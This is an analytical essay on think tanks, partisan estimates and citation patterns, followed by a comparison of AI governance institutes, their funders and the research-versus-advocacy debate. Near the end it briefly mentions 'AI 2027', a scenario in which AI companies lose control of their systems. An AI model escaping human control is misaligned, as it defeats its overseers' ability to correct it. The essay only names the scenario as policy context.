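The result for witnesses fits Fagan's theory best, because increases in testimony came before increases in polarization. But the analysis has only about twenty data points, one for each Congress, and a single event could account for much of the pattern. The Republican victory of 1994, for example, brought in both more Heritage witnesses and more conservative members. Wealthy conservative donors could also have paid for Heritage's growth while helping to elect conservative members.

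Polarization may also create think tanks. The number of American think tanks rose between 1903 and 2003 as Congress became more polarized, which makes sense if divided politicians want more analysis of their own. Fagan himself writes in LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* that committees are more likely to call think tank witnesses as an issue becomes more polarized.

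Fagan has since narrowed the claim. In *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (Fagan, 2022), he concludes that think tanks were probably a mechanism through which other forces polarized politics. In an interview about his book *The Thinkers* (Grossmann, 2024, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*), Fagan says the correlation is too close to be causal, because a causal reading would imply that nothing else mattered.

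His account of the mechanism is more persuasive than the correlation. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford read the same conservative magazines as the people who later worked at Heritage. But when they had a problem to solve, they asked neutral experts, who gave them much the same options they would have given a Democrat. With Heritage's help, a conservative president could choose a conservative option that somebody had already worked out, so the think tank could change policy without changing the president's beliefs.

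### Estimates that favor one side

A proposal is a recommendation for what the government should do, and an estimate is a prediction of what will happen if it does. Fagan compared the four think tanks' estimates with those of the CBO and other nonpartisan sources on five policies, including the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the 2017 tax cuts.

| Think tank | Estimates on the five policies |
|---|---|
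| Heritage | Made its own every time, always to the right of the nonpartisan ones |
| Center for American Progress | Made its own three times, two to the left and one to the right |
| AEI | Made one to the right, and otherwise mostly accepted nonpartisan figures or published nothing |
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | Never made its own, and always used nonpartisan figures |

Four nonpartisan groups predicted that the 2017 tax cuts would make the economy between 0.4 and 0.85 percent larger in 2027. Heritage predicted a long-run gain of 2.2 percent, most of it within ten years. The Center on Budget used the average of the four nonpartisan estimates.

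The Center on Budget is as closely tied to Democrats as Heritage is to Republicans, so a party-aligned think tank doesn't have to produce slanted numbers. It can accept the CBO's figures and argue about whom a bill would hurt. Fagan warns that the five policies he studied may not represent the think tanks' other work, since all were prominent enough to attract several competing estimates. He also assumes that the nonpartisan estimates are the right standard, although nonpartisan economic forecasts can be wrong too.

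The debate over a 2013 immigration bill shows the harm a slanted estimate can do. Heritage reported that giving legal status to 11 million undocumented immigrants would cost $5.3 trillion. That figure included state and local spending and covered fifty years, which works out to about $106 billion a year. Journalists still reported it as comparable to the CBO's estimate that the whole bill would reduce the federal deficit by $459 billion.

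Within two days, a *Washington Post* blogger published a list of errors in the report's method. Two days later, the same blogger described a dissertation in which one of the report's authors had argued that Hispanic immigrants would have children and grandchildren with low IQs. Heritage distanced itself from the dissertation, and the author resigned.

The report damaged Heritage's reputation among people who already doubted it and probably among some who didn't. But it put a very large number into the debate, and the bill never became law, which was the outcome Heritage wanted. Nobody can say how much the report contributed to that, since many Republicans opposed the bill anyway.

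### How a Heritage idea became a Democratic law

Think tanks on both sides contributed a good deal to the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans. Fagan traces their role in the interview with Grossmann.

In the late 1980s, Stuart Butler of Heritage wanted to cover everyone without replacing private insurance. But if insurers had to accept sick people, healthy people could wait until they were ill to buy a policy, and the market would collapse. Butler's plan required everyone to have insurance, helped those who couldn't afford it, and required insurers to accept all applicants. The Republican senator John Chafee included a version in a 1990s bill as an alternative to Bill Clinton's plan, and Mitt Romney later used it in Massachusetts.

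Democrats reached a similar plan through their own institutions. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic senator, worked on health care at the Center for American Progress for several years and wrote a book that set out much of what Barack Obama later proposed. In early 2010 the Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to overcome Republican filibusters. Staff at the Center on Budget, some of whom had recently come from Congress's research agencies, wrote a memo on how to finish passing the plan under budget rules that require only a simple majority, and Obama's White House followed it.

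Heritage's idea influenced a law that Heritage opposed. Democrats could borrow the plan without trusting Heritage, because they could examine the reasoning themselves and a Republican governor had already tried the plan. An estimate is harder to borrow from an opponent, because few members of Congress can check an economic model and the rest have to rely on whoever built it.

The memo also shows how alignment and expertise can work together. Its writers knew the budget rules from their time in neutral agencies, and the White House listened to them as allies. Fagan thinks the law would have turned out differently without the think tanks. He may be right, but such stories often come from participants, who tend to remember their own contribution best.

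### Who cites think tanks

Kim and colleagues looked more broadly, at two million documents from 231 think tanks and more than a hundred federal, state and city bodies. They call a document "science-based" if it cites at least one scientific publication, which is a low bar.

Government bodies mostly cited other parts of government for documents that weren't science-based. Think tanks led among science-based documents, by an especially wide margin in Congress, where they received close to 58 percent of citations to science-based documents. They were the top source in 13 of 17 policy areas but in only 8 of 22 scientific fields, although those eight fields accounted for more than half of the citations.

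The table shows how much party control changed the odds that a committee document cited at least one document from each kind of think tank. The changes are calculated from the coefficients that Kim and colleagues report.

| Think tank cited | House under Democrats rather than Republicans | Senate under Democrats rather than Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +51% | +38% |
| Non-ideological | +13%* | +17%* |
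| Right-leaning | −20% | +18%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Under Democratic control, right-leaning think tanks' odds fell by only a fifth in the House and did not measurably fall in the Senate. Their side's loss of power therefore did them little harm, perhaps because the minority party still invites witnesses and writes its own views into committee reports.

The division was much sharper among think tanks themselves. Left-leaning institutions cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutions cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. Part of this difference arises because the sample has 72 left-leaning think tanks and only 49 right-leaning ones. If every institution were equally likely to be cited, the left would cite itself about 1.5 times as often as it cited the right, and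 the right would cite itself 0.7 times as often as it cited the left. Relative to that baseline, the left favored its own side by a factor of about seven and the right by about three. This correction is rough because some institutions publish far more than others.

Left-leaning think tanks became more insular, but right-leaning ones did not, and their citations of left-leaning work increased slightly but remained rare. Kim and colleagues suggest that new advocacy groups on the left had tightened the left's internal networks.

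None of these figures measure whether the people citing a report believed it. A committee may cite a study to attack it, and a think tank may cite an ally's report out of courtesy. Committee documents also include hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, so a Heritage witness who mentions a Heritage report can make it look as though the committee cited Heritage, even if nobody on the committee found the report convincing.

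### Whether science helps a think tank reach the other side

Think tanks that cited science more often received more citations from other think tanks, whatever their ideology. Citing science was also linked to citing think tanks from other ideological camps, especially when the science was itself highly cited. This link held when Kim and colleagues compared documents from the same think tank, so it doesn't depend only on careful institutes being both more scientific and more open.

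But science did not lead the left and the right to cite each other. Both sides cited non-ideological organizations more, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Shared sources are useful because opponents can at least argue from the same numbers, but sharing them does not mean that liberal analysts were persuaded to take Heritage's studies seriously.

Kim and colleagues stress that they found only an association. Less divisive subjects may attract more scientific work. There is also reason not to expect too much from citing science, because think tanks cited more of it during the same decades in which their citations became more polarized.

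The two sides also use different science. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled ones.

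Even on the same question, the two sides rarely cited the same papers. The left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited work on who gains and loses income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited work on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Both institutes relied on research, but someone who read only one document would have missed the research on either income or jobs.

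Scientific credentials may also impress Democrats more than Republicans. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists and judges. Among Democrats, 96 percent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 percent trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64 percent and 10 percent. A think tank that hires scientists should therefore expect to gain some credibility with Republicans, but less than with Democrats.

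Some research reaches both parties. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that think tank documents received more citations in later policy documents when they used papers cited by both left- and right-of-center sources. They received 36.9 percent more than documents that used only papers cited by one side, after accounting for topic, year and the think tank itself. The difference was 65 percent for right-leaning think tanks and 26 percent for left-leaning ones.

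This could mean that shared evidence makes a report useful to more people, or that better analysts know the standard papers and also write reports worth citing. The shared papers tended to be older and more prominent in their fields. They were concentrated in areas such as monetary policy and health care costs, and were scarce in climate policy and in research on race, gender and inequality. In computer science, papers reached both parties at only 20 to 25 percent of the rate expected by chance. A think tank that works on one of these subjects has less shared evidence to draw on, however careful it is.

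### When advocacy costs influence and when it buys it

Advocacy influences policy most when a think tank's allies hold power and already want to act. Before the 1980 election, Heritage wrote a plan for every federal agency, and Ronald Reagan gave it to his department heads and hired many of the people who wrote it. Democrats' opinion of the plan hardly mattered, because Reagan could appoint people and change many policies without them. Heritage has written a new plan for every presidential election since, most recently Project 2025.

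A think tank also has more influence when readers can judge its proposal for themselves and few neutral analysts compete with it. A think tank can succeed in these conditions without much expertise. Indiana University's *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025) finds that organizations with conservative education agendas have generally been the most successful at advancing their proposals, even when they have relatively little training in the subject.

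Advocacy reduces a think tank's influence more when a bill needs votes from both parties, or when the main reader is a civil servant who will have to defend the source to the next government. The loss is greatest when the think tank asks readers to accept a number they can't check. Heritage's opponents could use its health insurance plan, but they had no reason to accept its forecast for the 2017 tax cuts.

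Being tied to one party is also risky, even for a think tank that has benefited from it, because its allies may lose an election or change their minds. Republicans changed theirs on climate change. The party's 2008 platform supported a "market-based" system to cut emissions, but its 2012 platform opposed that approach. Fagan credits conservative think tanks with part of this change, though he says they may have been "pushing on an open door". A think tank that had spent those years designing a carbon market for Republicans would have lost its main audience, and Democrats might have wondered why it had been working for Republicans.

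The Center on Budget has managed this risk better than most, at least in the cases Fagan studied. It takes sides on policy but uses the same figures as everyone else. Democrats can rely on it as an ally, and a Republican who disagrees with its conclusions can still check its numbers against the CBO's.

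## How AI governance institutes compare with the older models

An AI governance institute is a nonprofit or university-based organization that mainly researches and advises on public policy for AI. GovAI, one of the first, dates from 2016, almost thirty years after Weaver published his typology. Studies of think tanks' credibility and influence mostly omit these institutes. A comparison with Brookings, RAND and Heritage therefore has to rely on press reports and what the institutes publish about themselves.

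### Seven organizations by Weaver's criteria

GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) work only on AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also studies biotechnology and China's military. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, added AI to older programs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants to speed up science, technology and industry. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed in 2025, pressed Congress for strict safety laws.

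Most of the information in the table comes from the organizations themselves. The information on RAND's AI work and CNAS comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and the information on IFP comes from Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), an announcement by a foundation that supported IFP early on.

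| Organization | Staff | Funders | Product and promotion | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Researchers, many on one-year visits | Foundations and individuals | Papers, private analysis, training programs | University without students |
| IAPS | Policy researchers | Foundations and individuals | Research on AI standards, computing power and international governance | University without students |
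| CSET | Specialists in data, languages, technology and national security | Mainly one foundation, with some companies | Long data studies, testimony, briefings, press | University without students |
| RAND's AI work | Researchers, some from the White House | Government contracts, plus foundation grants for AI | Reports and testimony | Contract researcher |
| CNAS | Defense and technology experts | "A broad range of sources" | Research by experts who argue their own views | Mixed |
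| IFP | Policy specialists | Foundations, at least at the start | Work on science policy, skilled immigration and AI | Advocacy tank |
| CAIP | Volunteers at first, then professional advocates | Private donors | A model bill, short papers, meetings with congressional staff | Advocacy tank |

The last column is a judgment, since all seven depart from their model somewhere.

CSET comes closest to the old Brookings. For one 2025 report, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to learn how Chinese companies work with the country's military. CSET then launched the report much as Heritage would have. The *Wall Street Journal* got an exclusive, and the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote at a conference based partly on the findings, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

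CSET's *Funding Policy* states, "We do not advocate for policies", though it allows researchers to assess which actions would promote security. In 2025 three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI. CNAS similarly takes no institutional positions, but Paul Scharre, one of its researchers, has argued for licensing advanced AI. It is reasonable to distinguish an institution's position from its researchers' views, since a university has no position on income tax even if half its economists do. But a congressional aide who dislikes licensing will probably associate Scharre's view with CNAS.

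RAND became the standard example of a contract research organization by working for the military, but its AI work partly departs from that model. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy didn't set the research question the way a government agency would have, although everyone involved knew that the foundation worried about catastrophic risks.

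That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another donor's network. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said he asked this because the plan was not yet final. The staffers presumably listened to him partly because he worked at RAND, a contract researcher with a reputation for neutral analysis, even though RAND had not published the plan.

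CAIP focused so heavily on advocacy that it barely counts as a think tank. In less than two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and published 14 research papers, and its director considered its model bill the most important thing it had written. As a 501(c)(4), it could campaign openly for particular laws and candidates, and it endorsed two candidates for Congress. Heritage can campaign this way only through a sister organization.

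IFP describes itself as nonpartisan but has a cause, which makes it the kind of advocacy think tank that Abelson called ideological without being partisan. Caleb Watney, who co-founded it in 2022, had worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, founded by moderate Democrats, and at two free-market organizations, R Street and the Mercatus Center. Older free-market think tanks such as Cato have also taken up AI and argue for lighter regulation. They are easy to classify because they apply their decades-old view of government to AI.

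The safety-focused institutes are harder to place on that scale because their strongest conviction is about the technology and doesn't imply a view on the size of government. Rich's method of sorting think tanks by their mission statements would probably put GovAI, IAPS and even CAIP among those with no identifiable ideology, alongside the Carnegie Endowment.

### What the independence rules cover

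IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organizations and relies on philanthropies and individual donors. It is legally part of another think tank, Rethink Priorities, and answers to its board. GovAI has the same rule about companies, although the web page stating it is partly out of date and still lists a former legal sponsor. The funders GovAI thanks in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) are consistent with the rule: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors.

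CSET takes money from companies and lists its donors by the size of their gifts. Google's charitable arm gave between $1 million and $10 million. Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Gifts from all the named companies, Google's charitable arm and an AI industry safety fund add up to between $1.3 million and $11.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico. If CSET's list covers its whole history, Open Philanthropy has given at least eight times as much as the industry.

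So the rules are strictest about a smaller dependence than the one on foundations. Relying on one foundation should be about as dangerous as a contract researcher's reliance on one client. GovAI has acknowledged that most of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces a grant description showing that in 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded IAPS $11.5 million over two years, or nearly $5.8 million a year. An institute that lost a grant of that size could hardly replace it with small donations.

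Rules about money also don't cover careers and access. GovAI advises leading AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that define when a model would be too dangerous and what the company would do about it. It says its alumni have worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among other places. Four of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows on its *Team* page work at Google DeepMind, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe.

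GovAI and CSET both have rules for conflicts of interest. GovAI asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict. CSET keeps an internal register of outside interests and reviews it regularly and whenever a new project starts. These rules can deal with declared conflicts, but they can't do much about a researcher who hopes for a job at Google DeepMind next year and quietly picks a subject less likely to offend the company. There is no evidence that this has happened at GovAI, although self-censorship seldom leaves evidence.

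### GovAI's move to Washington

GovAI has changed its position more than any other institute in the table. According to its website, it began at Yale, became an academic center at Oxford in 2018, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London. On November 13, 2026, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office in Washington and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Even two dozen would exceed the 17 people on its entire research team at the end of 2025.

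In Medvetz's terms, GovAI has moved from academia towards politics. It still publishes in peer-reviewed journals, but it now calls itself a think tank, and it shares some of its analysis privately with governments and companies. Its spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million.

GovAI resembles Weaver's "university without students," but it also trains people, which his typology doesn't cover. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for fewer than a hundred places on its three-month fellowships, and about 60 percent of its alumni move into longer-term work on AI governance within a year. It also runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and other think tanks, so some of its students are the officials it wants to advise. The fourth group will finish the course in December 2026.

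GovAI's training could be a better route to influence than any paper. A Senate aide who spends twelve weeks with GovAI's material will learn its vocabulary, meet its researchers and know whom to call when a bill arrives. Heritage also put people into government, but it sent them to an administration that shared its politics. GovAI's alumni have gone to the Senate, the Commerce Department, the UK's AI Security Institute and Heritage. That range suggests the training does not tie people to one party, though they may still share a view of AI.

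In 2026 GovAI also began to recruit fellows with experience in communications and issue advocacy for projects other than traditional research. This is a small step, and most of GovAI's Washington output still looks like scholarship on practical questions. In the past year its researchers have written about AI and American jobs, the cost of building data centers, and why the US military is slow to adopt AI.

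This may be a bad time for an institute to offer neutral expertise. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that officials already have opinions about AI and no longer have much need for experts to explain what it is, and that advising them has therefore become more like other political advocacy, which takes allies and political capital. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for its experts' help, which points the other way. But some of those requests come from companies, and an institute is unlikely to admit to falling demand in its annual report.

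### One donor behind many institutes

Open Philanthropy has supported all seven organizations in the table except CAIP. The funder's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of the movement's members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

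Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants that resemble those of the conservative foundations that built up think tanks in the 1970s and 1980s. Its 2025 grant to IAPS was for general support, so IAPS could decide how to spend it, and RAND's chief executive had similar freedom. But the projects it favors are closer to those of older foundations than to those of the conservative ones. Its call for AI governance proposals asks for research that works out the "pros and cons" of policy options and for summaries of existing research. The Heritage Foundation's founders had little patience for balanced studies of that kind.

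In 2022 Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government and think tanks and pays their salaries. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to do this. By October 2023, Politico reported, Horizon fellows worked for three senators who were leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and for a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and at RAND and CSET.

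Politico's sources had two main objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, thought the network was drawing Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Others saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose board included an Open Philanthropy program officer and whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Raji argued that licensing would protect companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, because few competitors could afford to comply.

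Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs mainly on the companies that build them, which would help smaller firms. He also said that many Open Philanthropy grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

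Politico established who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but it did not find a fellow who had changed a bill at Open Philanthropy's request. Spokespeople for two of the four senators, Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, said the senators made their own policy decisions. Moskovitz's pledge also makes personal profit an unlikely motive. A more plausible worry is that the foundation skewed the debate by choosing sincere people who already agreed with it. The fellowships also met a need, since Congress had cut its own expert staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped such programs would one day be unnecessary.

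The institutes also share people. Matheny was CSET's founding director before he worked in the White House and then took over RAND. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and now runs it on an interim basis, sits on GovAI's board. The AI program director at Longview, one of GovAI's funders, is a GovAI affiliate. Richard Danzig is a GovAI affiliate, a consultant to RAND and a small donor to CSET. Washington has always worked somewhat like this, and a field this new has a limited number of experienced people to appoint. But an outsider who consults three of these institutes may not get three independent opinions.

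### AI safety as an epistemic community

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the wider network as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines how this community forms through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

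The AI safety community's campus groups, forums, forecasts and donors help to sustain one another. A student might join a campus group, read the same few books as the other members and get advice on choosing a career in AI safety. Later, at a technology company or policy institute, the former student might still read the community's forums, rely on its members' forecasts and apply for money from donors who read the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate in this setting, and that the community has carried both into public debate about AI.

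Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace many of the shared ideas to two early organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Members of the two organizations wrote most of the influential early articles, though only a minority of them had a background in technical AI research, and later researchers kept much of their vocabulary. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They also point out that because some of the harms lie in the future, the community gets little feedback on whether its strategies work. A more varied membership wouldn't solve that problem.

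Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel groups out of their analysis, such as researchers who work on bias and other present harms, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists also share methods, journals and assumptions. A shared culture doesn't make a conclusion wrong, but six institutes that agree after reading the same forecasts provide much weaker confirmation than six that reach the same conclusion from different starting points.

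The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction risks freely in private obscure the subject in public. CeSIA did so too when it removed the page about risks from its website, which made it look more institutional. Its head now regrets this. The essay also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organizations, most of which had publicly called for international limits on AI. The final text named no specific risk, for fear that officials would dismiss the rest of the letter.

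These observations come from one insider, who warns readers to discount the essay because CeSIA does the kind of work it recommends. If the observations are accurate, some AI governance institutes share the muted ideology of Weaver's university without students because they leave the conviction that motivates their work out of their documents. Brookings scholars were supposed to keep their convictions out of the analysis itself.

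### Whether donors fund too much research

CAIP did the opposite and told congressional staff directly that AI might cause a catastrophe. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would close within a month unless new donors came forward, because its traditional donors had declined to keep funding it. No new donors came forward, and it closed. His appeal was the first in a series of posts arguing that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research.

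Green-Lowe's case starts with congressional staffers, many of whom had never heard that AI could threaten public safety, or had never heard the argument explained calmly. A research paper doesn't reach them by itself. Someone has to ask for the meeting, come back each quarter and bring a proposal that an office can act on, because Congress wants laws that are politically popular as well as sound. CAIP's model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe said no other organization had written anything as comprehensive.

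He also described a bill introduced in 2024 that would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that terrorists couldn't order the ingredients of a bioweapon. The bill was relatively uncontroversial, but CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing it. He argued that when nobody else speaks up, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important.

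In later posts he counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He blamed the donors' staff, most of whom had been researchers and so more easily saw the merits of research. Few of them had ever tried to get a bill passed. The CeSIA essay continues the argument with a ratio of 3.6 to one and adds that donors treat repetition as waste, although officials rarely change their minds until several people have told them the same thing.

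At 3.6 researchers per advocate, advocates make up about 22 percent of the two groups combined. Heritage spent a similar share of its 2002 budget, 20 percent, on public and government affairs. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts money, and because Heritage's researchers wrote for Congress in a way that many AI researchers don't. Still, the figures don't show that the field spends unusually little on advocacy by the standards of think tanks. Green-Lowe is really comparing the field with political campaigns, where almost everyone is an advocate.

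CAIP's record is inconclusive. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, but Green-Lowe couldn't name them without breaching confidence, and none of the bills passed in an unusually unproductive Congress. Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP, and most of them left soon after the first professionals arrived. It didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. A donor who believed in advocacy could still have doubted CAIP, or could have given up on it just as it became good at advocacy.

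The best reply to Green-Lowe is that bad advocacy can harm more than the group responsible for it. A weak research paper mostly wastes its funding, but a clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into one party's cause or lock in a poor law. Officials might then trust other AI institutes less, a kind of spillover Rich describes. A foundation that supports most of the institutes in a field would suffer much of that harm, so it has good reason to be more selective about advocates than about researchers.

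The CeSIA essay answers that caution no longer protects anything, because AI policy is already partisan and the regulation already flawed. But a partisan issue can become more partisan, as climate policy did after 2008, so caution can still help. The essay's answer does show a limit to the donors' reasoning. The risk of bad advocacy is a reason to choose advocates carefully and to hire people who can tell good ones from bad, but not to leave most of the persuading to companies. The essay cites a count of senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, in which 84 of 97 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

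Research and advocacy also depend on each other more than the ratio implies. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies lose control of their systems. Most of the work on it went into the underlying forecasts, which gave other experts a reason to take it seriously. Yet most people read the story, which has one good ending and one terrible one, and not the forecasts. Both sides of the dispute can therefore fairly cite it as an example.

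Coefficient Giving has since dealt with part of Green-Lowe's complaint. In July 2026 it hired Watney from IFP to take over its grants on American AI policy. It praised his record of policy impact, and he began to build a team that includes "policy entrepreneurs". He has spent his career in think tanks that argue for a program, so he should be better placed than a former academic to judge whether a proposal can get through Congress. He may still prefer to fund think tanks. Donors also have a tax reason to prefer them, because gifts to a charity such as GovAI are deductible, unlike gifts to a campaigning organization such as CAIP.

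## What the scholarship predicts about the credibility of AI governance institutes

The analysts in Doberstein's study did not rate any briefs from GovAI, and the citations that Kim and colleagues traced end in 2021, before several of today's AI governance institutes existed. Forecasts of how people will treat these institutes therefore have to be based on how people treated Heritage, Brookings or the Fraser Institute. The table gives five such forecasts.

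| Prediction | What it rests on | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral officials will trust an institute less than a university for the same text | Doberstein's experiments with Canadian analysts | Officials think the institute has a cause, and have to defend their sources | Officials rate the two names equally |
| If AI policy divides by party, institutes will gain aligned readers and lose others | Experiments with congressional staff, Spanish politicians and American voters | Readers can tell which side an institute is on | Both parties go on using the same institutes after the split |
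| Institutes that share a funder will share its reputation | No direct test, only an inference from Rich's view that aggressive think tanks cost other experts trust | Readers know who funds whom, and care | Trust in one institute holds steady while critics discredit another with the same funder |
| Ambiguity between research and advocacy will help until critics force the question | Medvetz's interviews, and Farrell's account of Michael O'Hanlon | People still respect the label "research", and critics can reach the institute's audience | An institute keeps a broad audience through a long public challenge |
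| Work that cites strong science will travel further across camps | The citation data of Kim and colleagues and of Furnas and Wang | Both sides accept some of the same research | Only one camp cites an institute's best-sourced work |

Most of the evidence so far comes from the autumn of 2026, when critics with very different politics questioned the independence of organizations that warn about AI. Their main targets were METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses the companies that build them, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporting on AI. Both overlap with AI governance institutes in donors, staff and outlook, although neither is one itself because neither mainly gives policy advice. Their experience is therefore the closest available evidence of how the institutes would fare under similar criticism.

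### Officials and the university's advantage

A civil servant who reads an AI brief with GovAI's name on it will probably rate it as less credible than the same text from a university, since that is how Doberstein's analysts treated think tanks. The gap should be smaller than it was for the Fraser Institute, because few officials outside AI policy are likely to have a view of GovAI's ideology. Like the housing association that Cruz invented, a new institute might start out with a fair amount of trust, then lose some of it once officials learn what it wants.

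An official who sees Georgetown's name on a CSET report may find it as credible as other academic research, even though one foundation has paid for most of CSET's work. If so, GovAI lost some credibility with officials when it left Oxford in 2021, even if it gained freedom.

Officials also seldom get to choose between two versions of the same text. On November 5, 2026, the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on information that Anthropic had not made public. No professor could have written it without the same access. An official who wants to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research can use METR's estimate or take the company's word. The official might trust METR less than a university and still cite it, and an experiment that only collects ratings would miss this.

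Nobody has run the direct test, and journalists' descriptions are a weak substitute. An Associated Press story on the assessment, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), called METR "an independent monitoring group", although critics had been disputing the word "independent" for the previous two months. A reporter on deadline risks less by citing a source than a civil servant who puts one in a minister's briefing, so the label is little evidence of how officials see METR. It does suggest that the criticism had not yet changed how a large news agency described METR.

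### How partisan AI policy has become

In late September 2026, AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties held this view, despite a large gap between Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent). Similar shares of each party also wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

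The parties differed more about other goals. Republicans were more likely to want economic growth and success against China, while Democrats were more likely to want less environmental harm, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). An institute that writes about data centers and pollution may therefore look partisan sooner than one that writes about loss of control.

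In the poll, about 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. People who distrust both parties on a subject might welcome a source outside them, although the poll didn't cover institutes and many respondents have presumably never heard of any.

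Politicians were also divided, but not neatly by party. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) describes President Trump as dismissing worries about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. He also disagreed with a majority of his own party's voters, if the poll is right. In April, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the left among the endorsers of a joint declaration on AI. Labor unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported this, added that the new allies didn't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

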